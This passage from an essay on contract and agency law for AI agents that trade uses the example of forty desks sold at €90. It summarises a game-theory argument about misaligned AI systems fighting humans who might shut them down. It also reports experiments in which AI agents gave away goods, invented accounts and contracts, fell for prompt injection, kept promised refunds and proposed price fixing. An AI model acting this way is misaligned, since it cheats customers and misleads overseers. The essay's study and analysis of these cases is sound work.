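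Another objection is practical and treats the main attraction of agency law as a weakness. The rules relieve a principal of responsibility for acts outside the legal agent's authority. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, argues that agency therefore stops being useful "at precisely the point" where an AI system's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. The philosopher Matthew Oliver sees a bad incentive in the rules on harm. Because a principal's liability under those rules depends partly on control, a business could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less. A counterparty can at least pursue a human representative when the principal is not liable, but it cannot pursue an AI agent, so it bears any loss the deployer escapes.

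The rule on knowledge has the opposite effect, and may burden the deployer too heavily. DeMott sees some benefit, since the rule could "simplify litigation" against companies whose systems are hard to see into. But she warns that a principal might count as knowing every relevant fact that its AI agent had received, processed or inferred. In variant B, the owner's AI agent read the retailer's product page before it ordered, so the owner would "know" that the list price was €900. That seems fair enough, since the page will be in a log. It would be much less fair to treat her as knowing every desk price in the catalogues on which the developer had trained the model. Mik is wary of applying the rule to AI agents at all, because it was made for human memory, and nobody can easily extract what a neural network has stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

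DeMott does find a possible use for apparent authority, one part of agency law. When a business holds out a "non-person tool" to the public, the doctrine could supply "anchor points for liability". The business could not then object that it had never told the AI agent to generate a particular message, since customers cannot find out what instructions it gave the agent.

Mik disagrees with her here for two reasons. First, if the AI agent is a tool, its user is already liable, so apparent authority is redundant. Second, apparent authority depends on what the customer believes about a representative's powers, so the customer must at least perceive a representative. Mik doubts that shoppers distinguish between Amazon and a shopping bot on Amazon's website, and a Canadian tribunal likewise treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website in *Moffatt v Air Canada*. The doctrine would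 fit even worse if the AI agent worked out of the customer's sight, or if the customer also used an AI agent.

Her first reason is convincing if the aim is to make the deployer liable. It does not address the case for using agency law to limit the deployer's liability, because the tool view provides no such limit of its own. The second reason depends on the facts. A retailer that introduces its AI agent by name and announces what discounts it may give has presented customers with something much like a shop assistant. Besides, many shoppers may not think of a supermarket and its cashier as two entities, though the cashier is certainly a legal agent. But Mik is right about variant B, where no human on the buyer's side formed any belief about anyone's authority.

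### Forty desks at €90

If agency law applied, the owner of the small firm would have to show that the retailer's conduct gave her reason to think its AI agent could sell at €90. The retailer put the AI agent on its website to quote prices and gave her nobody else to ask. Under DeMott and Tan's exception for a sole point of contact, she could perhaps also rely on what the AI agent itself wrote. However, the website listed the desks at €900. A sensible buyer would doubt that any retailer lets its sales staff cut prices by 90 per cent, so without an explanation the discount was probably outside the AI agent's apparent authority. Her case would be stronger if the AI agent had told her that the model was discontinued and the warehouse had to be empty by Friday.

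The buyer should win in variant A, where the price is €700, because a salesperson can ordinarily agree to a bulk discount of that size. A secret minimum price of €800 would not change this, but she would lose if the retailer had published that minimum.

DeMott's view leads to much the same results, though the retailer must rely on the law of mistake, which would probably release it at €90 but not at €700. The burden of proof differs, because a buyer who relies on apparent authority has to prove that her belief was reasonable, while a seller who pleads mistake has to prove that the buyer knew or should have known of it. At €450, which could be a clearance price or a mistake, that burden might decide the case in the retailer's favour under agency law and in the buyer's under DeMott's view.

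The two views differ more clearly over promises that are unusual but do not look like mistakes. Suppose the AI agent sells the desks at the full €900 and promises that the retailer will buy them back in ten years for the same amount. On the tool view, the retailer may well have to honour the promise. Under agency law, the customer would have to explain why she thought someone selling desks in a chat window could commit the company to repurchasing them, and she might fail. If a human assistant had made the promise, she could then have sued him for claiming a power he did not have. The AI agent has no money and cannot be sued, so she would have no claim against anyone.

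## The view that AI systems should be able to contract in their own right

Some scholars would let AI systems own assets, make contracts and be held liable for breaking them, so that customers could bring claims against the system itself. The idea dates from the early 1990s, long before software could run a shop.

### From the AI trustee to the "electronic person"

The American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) whether an AI could serve as a trustee. A trustee owns property in their own name but has to manage it for someone else's benefit, so an AI trustee would buy, sell and sign contracts itself. Solum worried that an AI might lack the judgement to deal with unforeseen events, and that it could not compensate the beneficiaries if it mismanaged the property. He thought insurance could cover the losses, and that whether an AI had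 enough judgement depended on how well it actually performed. His article was a thought experiment, and the trustee he imagined would have owned nothing for its own benefit.

Tom Allen and Robin Widdison came closer to the case of the forty desks in *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996). They asked what the law should do when an autonomous computer agrees to terms that no human knew about. They considered making the computer a legal person, but somebody would then have to decide whether the person was the hardware, the software or both, and the parts might be in several places and have different owners. They also considered treating the computer's messages as its user's own, which is roughly what legislatures later did.

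Other writers have looked to Roman law, which let a slave owner set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with. The fund still belonged to the owner. If the slave ran up debts, the creditors could sue the owner, but normally only for up to the value of the fund plus whatever the owner had gained from the deal. The rule on enslaved shop managers had no such cap. The comparison is uncomfortable because the slave was a human being whom the law treated as property, but the relevant part is the fund, and Ugo Pagallo suggested a digital version of it in *The Laws of Robots* (2013).

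Suppose the retailer had put €10,000 into a registered fund for its AI agent. The owner of the small firm, who lost €32,400 when the retailer refused to deliver the 40 desks at €90 each, could recover only €10,000. If the AI agent were treated as a tool and the contract stood, the retailer would owe her the full amount. The fund therefore mainly protects the deployer. It also does not require the AI agent to have legal personality, since Roman slaves could have a similar fund without it.

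Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) and earlier articles that AI systems can already get most of what legal personality would give them. His scheme uses the limited liability company, an American form of business whose owners, called members, can arrange its affairs almost as they like in an operating agreement. The founder writes an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system directs, then resigns, leaving the company with no members. The company, now controlled by the AI system, can still own money and sign contracts.

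Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern reads these laws as letting the operating agreement override that rule. Critics such as Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would accept an arrangement the legislatures plainly did not intend. Even if Bayern is right, the company, not the AI system, is the party to the contract.

The idea got furthest politically in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The Parliament was mainly concerned with who pays for damage, though it also had in mind robots that deal independently with other people. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018, and a group advising the Commission on liability concluded in 2019 that the status was unnecessary. In October 2020 the Parliament declared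 that AI systems have no legal personality, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not give them any.

### Why each side attacks

Most of these proposals concern software that trades on somebody's behalf. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans would be safer if AI systems that pursue their own goals could make contracts. Their argument does not depend on whether an AI system is conscious.

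They have in mind a system that can plan strategically and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers do not want. It is moderately powerful, enough that humans can no longer be sure of controlling it but not enough that it can be sure of defeating them. Under present law, the company that built the system owns it and may delete or retrain it. The company will want to do so if another system would serve the company's purposes better, and police and courts would take the company's side. The system would achieve more of its goals if nobody could switch it off.

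Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each player can either attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
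| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving the humans alone. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The AIs therefore do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true of humans. Both attack and each gets 1,000, although each could have had 3,000 if both had left the other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

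The numbers are illustrative. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker takes resources the loser would have used, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that fighting destroys part of what both sides want, with more destroyed when both attack. They accept that one could model the situation differently, for instance as a game where each side would keep the peace if it could trust the other to do so.

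Humans and AIs could promise not to fight each other, but nobody could enforce that promise if the AIs broke it and won, because there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps no one left to bring it. Threatening the AIs with legal penalties would also do little to deter them, since they already expect humans to shut them down.

Some people would instead protect AI systems with a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein show that this works only for some payoffs. Suppose humans may still make the AIs work for them, but the law requires milder treatment, which shifts 1,500 from humans to the AIs. The AIs now get 1,500 by obeying, which beats the 1,000 they would get by fighting. Humans get 3,500, which beats the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 in the original table instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999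 to divide. That is too little, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that cost humans money.

### What the right to contract changes

Ordinary trade poses the same kind of dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 3 if the buyer pays and the seller delivers. If only one of them performs, that party gets nothing and the other gets 5. If neither performs, each gets 1. A buyer who expects the seller to cheat will not pay, so no trade takes place.

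A court that enforces contracts changes these payoffs. If the buyer takes the goods and refuses to pay, the seller sues and wins compensation, and each ends up with 2 after legal costs. Performing the contract brings each of them 3, so both perform.

A single exchange is worth only 3, compared with 5,000 for an attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 3 × 1,667 = 5,001, which is more than the attack is worth. An AI system might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, then do other work for more computing time. Each deal would be small enough for an ordinary court to enforce.

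The right to contract would be useless by itself. If an AI system had no property rights, the company that owned it could take the computing time as soon as the system earned it. The system would also need the right to sue in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs such as deliberate damage. Otherwise a human could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted a bad bargain. Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already have all these rights, though corporations are not human and do not necessarily share anyone's goals.

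### How far the model holds

The figure of 1,667 exchanges assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if later gains counted for less, trade would generally just need more rounds to be the better choice. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, endless trade is worth 3/*d* in total, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06 per cent. A party that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year and trades once a week would value endless trade at about 3,100, so it would rather attack. At 1,000 exchanges a year, the value rises to about 60,000. The argument therefore holds only if the parties are patient or trade very often. Salib and Goldstein do expect a great deal of trade, since they write of billions of agreements.

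The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, no matter how long the two sides have traded. In reality, trade would make both sides richer, so there would be more to seize.

Contracts also do not guarantee peace. If humans expect the AIs to attack, they do better by attacking as well, because they get 1,000 instead of nothing. The new game has two stable outcomes, peace and war, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If long-run trade is worth 6,000, for example, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one half. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law could help by giving each side a known pattern of behaviour to expect from the other. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying that contracts remove the reason to fight.

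Humans must also have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think they might, even to AI systems that are better at everything. They compare this to a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it in an hour, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI system that was short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers, since humans do not run on chips. But humans do need energy, so a system that was short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark". Peace between humans and AI systems therefore depends partly on which resource is scarce, which legislation cannot determine.

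A contract lawyer would most doubt the assumption that courts can bind the AI system. Cheating brings only 2 in the enforced game because a court takes money from the cheat. If the AI system could hide its money or move itself to a server abroad, it could accept payment, fail to perform and keep the 5. Humans would foresee this and refuse to deal with the system. The AI system would also doubt the courts, since humans staff them and could repeal its rights. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans would lose more from the end of trade than they gained by confiscation. That may be true of humans as a whole, but a single company could still profit by deleting its own system, and Salib and Goldstein themselves observe that everyone else would share the danger.

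Salib and Goldstein's case for contractual capacity concerns AI systems with goals of their own, so it also has little to do with the AI agent that sells desks. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines a start-up whose AI agents buy market data, negotiate patent licences and prepare an investment deal. He calls them "consumers of law" because they use contracts, and might one day use courts, without being legal persons. But the founder's company can be the party to all of these contracts and can sue if the data never arrive. An AI agent that works for somebody who can contract doesn't need capacity of its own in order to trade.

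### Which copy owes the desks?

Allen and Widdison's question about hardware and software has become harder to answer. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI model fix his slow internet connection. The model starts 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and together they route his traffic through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the models no longer exist and nobody can trace the one that approved the route. The original model and its copies might count as one AI actor or as 18, and it is unclear whether the other companies' models should be grouped with them.

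The same difficulty would arise with a furniture retailer's AI agent. The retailer's website may start a new copy of the agent for each customer, and the copy that sold 40 desks at €90 may have stopped running before the buyer asks where the desks are. Thousands of identical copies could be talking to other customers at that moment. If the agent were the debtor, the buyer would first have to find out which copy, if any, owed her the desks.

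Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs for AI systems. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's actions to a responsible human. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI actors from one another, each with lasting and coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. They propose to establish both through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.

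Every act of an A-corp would need a digital certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. The buyer of the desks would then have a claim against the A-corp and could ignore the copies. Arbel and colleagues expect the manager to hand out permissions carefully, because a careless manager would lose the money and computing power it needs for its goals, and badly run A-corps would go out of business. This is the weaker half of the proposal because it depends on how AI systems would respond to incentives, while the link from certificate to owner would work regardless of their goals.

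However, requiring a certificate could leave some buyers unprotected. An act without one would not legally count as the A-corp's, so a buyer who had only a convincing chat message would have no contract with the A-corp. If she had dealt with a human salesperson, the salesperson's apparent authority might have protected her. Another company's software could check for a certificate automatically, but a small-business owner ordering desks probably would not check.

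### Money and court orders

If the retailer sells its desks through an A-corp with €1,000 in the bank, the buyer who wins her case for €32,400 collects only €1,000. People already use ordinary companies to limit their liability this way, and courts make the owners pay only in unusual cases. A legislature could require a minimum fund or Solum's insurance before letting an AI system trade. Arbel and colleagues would also let courts hold the human owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. However, a fund large enough to cover every deal would tie up a lot of money, and an A-corp close to insolvency has little to lose by breaking another agreement.

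If an A-corp has money, collecting it would be fairly simple, because a court can order a bank to pay a creditor from the A-corp's account as it would from any other. An order to do something, such as deliver the desks, is harder to enforce. A human who defies such an order risks a fine or prison. A judge cannot imprison software, and would have to direct the order at a human manager or at the company that hosts the system, perhaps by freezing the system's computing account. That could be a serious threat to an AI system that needs computing power for any goal it has, unless another copy can carry on from a server that the court cannot reach. Deleting the system would be a poor remedy, because it could then neither deliver the desks nor earn the money to pay for them.

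### Could an AI system have a child's capacity?

A legislature could give AI systems limited legal capacity, as the law already does for children. A child can often enforce a contract that the other side cannot enforce against her. In the English case *Nash v Inman* (1908), a tailor sued an under-age Cambridge student for the price of clothes, including eleven fancy waistcoats, and lost because he could not show that the student needed them. American courts generally let a minor undo a purchase while under age or shortly afterwards, though states differ on what she must give back.

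These rules would work badly for AI agents. The retailer's AI agent could withdraw from the sale of the desks while the buyer remained bound by it. The law accepts this imbalance for children because they are inexperienced and adults might exploit them. Few people would want to give an AI agent the same protection against its customers, and sensible customers would refuse to deal with an agent that had it. Parents are not normally liable for their children's contracts, so copying this part of the law would also release the retailer from its agent's contracts.

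German law offers a better pattern. A child's contract is valid from the start if she performs it with money her parents gave her for that purpose or to spend as she liked. Parents can also authorise a child to run a business, with the family court's approval, and she then has full capacity for the transactions it involves. A legislature could similarly license an AI system to sell only furniture and require it to pay from a fixed fund. Contracts within the licence would bind both sides, so the AI system could not cancel them at will.

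### Who would be responsible?

The main objection to all these schemes is that they could let humans escape responsibility. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that Pope Leo XIV raised this objection to a meeting of AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. "Machines are tools, not persons," he told them. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

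The sale of the desks shows how this could happen. On the tool view, the buyer has a claim against a retailer with a warehouse and a bank account. If the law put the AI agent in the retailer's place, she could recover only from the money the retailer had chosen to put in the agent's fund. Supporters can reply that companies limit their owners' liability too, and that a statute could keep the deployer liable alongside the AI system. But if the deployer remains liable for everything, the customer gains very little from a second debtor with less money. The objection is therefore hard to answer for AI agents that work for businesses. It is weaker against Salib and Goldstein's argument, which concerns an AI system that may have escaped the control of any human who could be responsible for it.

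Several American legislators share the Pope's concern. According to The Regulatory Review, the sponsor of a bill in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from shifting responsibility for accidents "onto the AI". SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes him saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". The sponsor of a bill in Ohio had a religious reason, the belief that only humans bear God's image.

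| State | Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No personhood for AI, animals, objects or the environment | In force since 2022 |
| North Dakota | No legal personhood for AI | In force since 2023 |
| Utah | No public body may grant or recognise AI personhood | In force since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI excluded from the definition of "person" | Enacted in April 2026 |
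| Ohio | AI declared nonsentient and barred from personhood | Before a House committee in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No legal personhood for AI | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, not enacted |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington, Wisconsin | Similar bans, some of them covering much more than AI | Introduced, not enacted |
| Kentucky | AI not a person, and no shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

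Few of the bills are still pending in December 2026. Ohio's bill was in committee in April, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and it lapses if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year. Eger (2026), in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump’s order*, reported in June that most of Oklahoma's AI bills had stalled. The regular 2026 sessions in Missouri, South Carolina, Washington and Wisconsin have ended, so sponsors there would normally have to reintroduce their bills in 2027. The Kentucky legislature next meets in January, when it could take up the bill described in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

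The enacted bans leave room for some of the schemes. The text in *Idaho Legislation* preserves the status of corporations and other business entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. A limited liability company that follows an AI system's directions is still a limited liability company, so the ban does not clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement. An A-corp would be a new kind of entity, and Idaho would probably need to amend its law to allow one. Newer bills go further. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would stop AI from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. The bar on corporate office looks like a direct obstacle to an AI manager.

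Critics think the bans solve the wrong problem. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that the law can already hold several parties liable for one harm, so a ban on AI liability does not make any company more accountable. The paper takes no firm position on whether AI systems should have legal personality, and would leave the question open. The Regulatory Review's article suggests that the bans should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. That would keep the present rule for the retailer's AI agent while allowing for systems that nobody has built yet. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's ban, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

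### Promises made to AI models

Some developers now make promises to their own models. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences it expressed about later models, though it did not promise to act on them.

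No model could enforce these commitments, because it cannot be a party to a lawsuit. Even a human in its position would struggle in an English or American court, since Anthropic asked for nothing in return and courts there seldom enforce a promise without consideration. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish did ask for something in return in an experiment published in January 2025. They offered a Claude model money to spend on its own preferences if it disclosed that it objected to its training, but the model was still not a legal person. Salib and Goldstein make the general point that owners may go back on promises to their AI systems whenever they like.

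A customer or investor who relied on a developer's false public statement could perhaps sue or complain to a regulator, but the remedy would compensate them and might do nothing for the deleted model.

American law has a closer precedent in trusts for pets. An owner can leave money for a dog's care, and a court can appoint someone to make sure the trustee spends it on the dog, without the dog becoming a legal person. No comparable statute exists for software, but a developer that wanted to bind itself could make its promise to a human organisation instead. For example, it could sign a contract with a charity, give it a copy of the weights and pay it to keep them safe. The charity could sue if the developer broke the agreement, even in a state that bars AI personhood.

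## How AI agents behave when they bargain and perform

A retailer has less reason to complain about its AI agent's prices if it could have foreseen the errors. If an AI system contracted in its own right, as Salib and Goldstein propose, people would trade with it only if they expected it to keep its promises. Since 2025, AI companies and university researchers have let AI agents buy and sell, sometimes with real goods, and recorded what went wrong. Most of these experiments used small sums, simulated markets or models that developers have since replaced, so they are more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes AI agents make than for estimating how often current agents make them.

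### A shop that sold below cost

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, acting as an AI agent, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Anthropic set up the trial with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for safety. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

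An Anthropic employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others soon wanted metal cubes too. The shop's AI agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and lost money on them. Customers talked it into discounts, some on prices it had already quoted, and it gave a few items away. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. If that account had belonged to a stranger, a customer who paid into it could have argued that she had followed the shop's payment instructions.

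Few people know what a shop pays for a tungsten cube, so a price below cost may not look suspicious. An innocent buyer would be in much the same position as the owner who orders desks at €700, and the shop would have trouble getting out of the sale. But many of the customers in this trial were not innocent, since Anthropic's employees tried to make the AI agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

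The second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a longer trial with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The AI agent could now see what each item cost, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as a manager. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and the number of refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the manager, which ran on the same model as the first agent and had many of the same weaknesses. A court might therefore not accept a second AI agent as proof that the deployer supervised the first carefully.

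The simple fixes matter more for the law. Now that Anthropic has published these results, a business that lets an AI agent quote prices without showing it the costs would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a sale below cost.

The agent's vulnerability to deliberate pressure was harder to fix. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the AI agent in their newsroom, and Anthropic says they found creative ways to get free goods from it. The reporters were trying to break the system, and a court would probably have little sympathy for a real customer who did the same and then sued for the goods.

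### Budgets and minimum prices

Nobody counted the office shop's successful conversations, so its error rate is unknown. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured an error rate by having nine models bargain with each other over cars, electronics and real estate. The researchers collected real retail prices for 100 products, had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale prices, and used 50 of the products in the main test. They instructed the buyer's AI agent never to exceed its budget and the seller's AI agent never to sell below the wholesale price it was given. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, with five different budgets.

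| Model | Bought over budget (%) | Sold below wholesale (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |

The weakest models broke their limits most often, but o3, the best bargainer, exceeded its budget far more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

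Ordinary shoppers would probably see fewer breaches, because all nine models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the test was harsh. Every breach occurred with the three budgets below the retail price. The lowest was 20 per cent below wholesale, so no deal could satisfy both sides and the right response was to walk away.

If a retailer's AI agent sold below cost as often as o4-mini did, it would make about 31 such sales in 10,000 negotiations. The retailer could be fairly sure that some negotiations would go wrong without knowing in advance which ones. It is a separate legal question how much a user must foresee before a court holds the user to an agent's mistake.

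To tell when the parties had a deal, the experiment used GPT-4o to classify each message from the buyer's side as an acceptance, a rejection or a continuation. This is close to the objective test, since the classification depended on the words and not on anything inside the buyer's model. Some of the recorded breaches may be classification errors by GPT-4o.

Some AI agents also paid more than the retail price when they had a large budget. Zhu and colleagues had told them not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when the seller's AI agent asked, and it then raised its price towards the buyer's budget. A human buyer whose AI agent overpaid in this way would have little legal recourse. Her agent stayed within its spending limit, so even under agency law she would normally have to pay, and a high price alone is not a mistake about what the parties agreed.

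### When one side has the better model

Zhu and colleagues also compared deals between unequal models. Their baseline used DeepSeek-R1 as both buyer and seller, and they then replaced it on one side with GPT-3.5 or one of the two Qwen models. The weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more than the baseline, while the weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models, real people and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee then got an AI agent with $100 to spend, which posted offers on Slack and bargained for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, including the one whose deals the employees carried out, every agent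 used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead.

The AI agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Across all four markets, a seller represented by Opus received $2.68 more for the same item than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The gap may be wider than in the older experiment because a second-hand bike has no list price to guide the bargaining.

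The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Whether people had told their AI agents to bargain hard also made no statistically significant difference.

Contract law does not correct differences like these. Courts in England and the United States rarely ask whether a price was fair, and a party usually cannot escape a contract just because the other side bargained better. Even if the law offered a remedy, people who don't notice they have done badly would not seek it, so a consumer with a cheap model might lose a little on every purchase without ever disputing one.

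UETA has provided for contracts between two electronic agents since 1999, and California has enacted that rule, so Anthropic went too far when it wrote that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". A court would find it harder to decide what some of the deals meant. One employee ended up buying a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and although the purchase was poor, the contract was clear. But another employee told her AI agent to buy a gift for itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf, although Claude cannot own them.

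One AI agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house. The story did no harm, but in many legal systems a party can undo a contract it made because of a false statement of fact. Anthropic describes such inventions as a risk for anyone who uses a system like this without more safeguards. The employees taking part were volunteers dealing with coworkers, and none had much to gain by exploiting the agents' mistakes.

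### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, tested whether AI agents sent to compare prices actually compare them. In its simulated market, AI agents represented customers and either restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, at the lowest price.

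The customers' AI agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and hardly ever took the third. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so this figure alone does not show that customers lost money. In another test, Bansal and colleagues gave the AI agents 100 search results instead of three, and the total benefit to customers fell by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44 per cent with GPT-5, which they had set to do very little reasoning, and by only 4 per cent with GPT-4o. One of the smaller models, Qwen3-14B, sometimes bought from business after business for no apparent reason, and sometimes stopped before it had paid.

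Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat. A few advertised invented awards or reviews, and others used prompt injection, planting text that an AI model may mistake for an instruction from its user. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent their customers' money to these businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt. Prompt injection is a less familiar way to mislead a customer than inventing an award, because the planted text isn't meant for humans to read. But a business that used it could hardly claim to have relied innocently on the resulting order.

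The market kept no record of past deals, so a cheated customer could not warn others or avoid the same restaurant next time. Reviews and repeat business might reduce these problems in a real market. The agents' habit of accepting early may matter more for contract law, because a seller who receives a clear acceptance has no duty to ask whether the buyer looked elsewhere.

### Forgotten promises and unpaid refunds

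An AI agent can break a promise because it has forgotten making it. The agent running Anthropic's office shop relied on notes because the shop's full history was too long for its model to take in at once. After an employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The announcement was not a contract, because nobody had given anything in return for it. But the agent could have forgotten an order in the same way, and the deployer would still have owed the goods.

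The AI agent also referred to agreements that never existed. It claimed to have signed its first contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in *The Simpsons*. An AI agent's later account of a deal is therefore poor evidence of its terms, and the original messages are much better.

Newer models have better memories, but an agent can also break an agreement it remembers. In Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench, an AI agent manages a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and it scores each model only by how much money it has at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* recounts that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a simulated customer for an expired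 chocolate bar and then did not pay. The model had not forgotten the refund, and its stated reason for not paying was that "every dollar matters".

Later models did not improve steadily. In May 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. In June, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price fixing in a set of competitive runs. In July, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

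In the same test, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one (Vending Times, 2026). These agreements coordinated prices, which American law forbids, so a court would not award damages for breaking them. The unpaid refunds are better evidence of breach of contract, because a shop that agrees to refund a customer for faulty goods normally owes the money.

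The models' reasoning gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's argument that enforcement changes behaviour. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because it saw no clear penalty. Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices after reasoning that doing so was risky and probably against the rules. However, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that a model may behave worse when it suspects that no real people are affected, so simulations could exaggerate misconduct. But misconduct also occurs outside simulations. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

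### Hiring staff and ordering eggs

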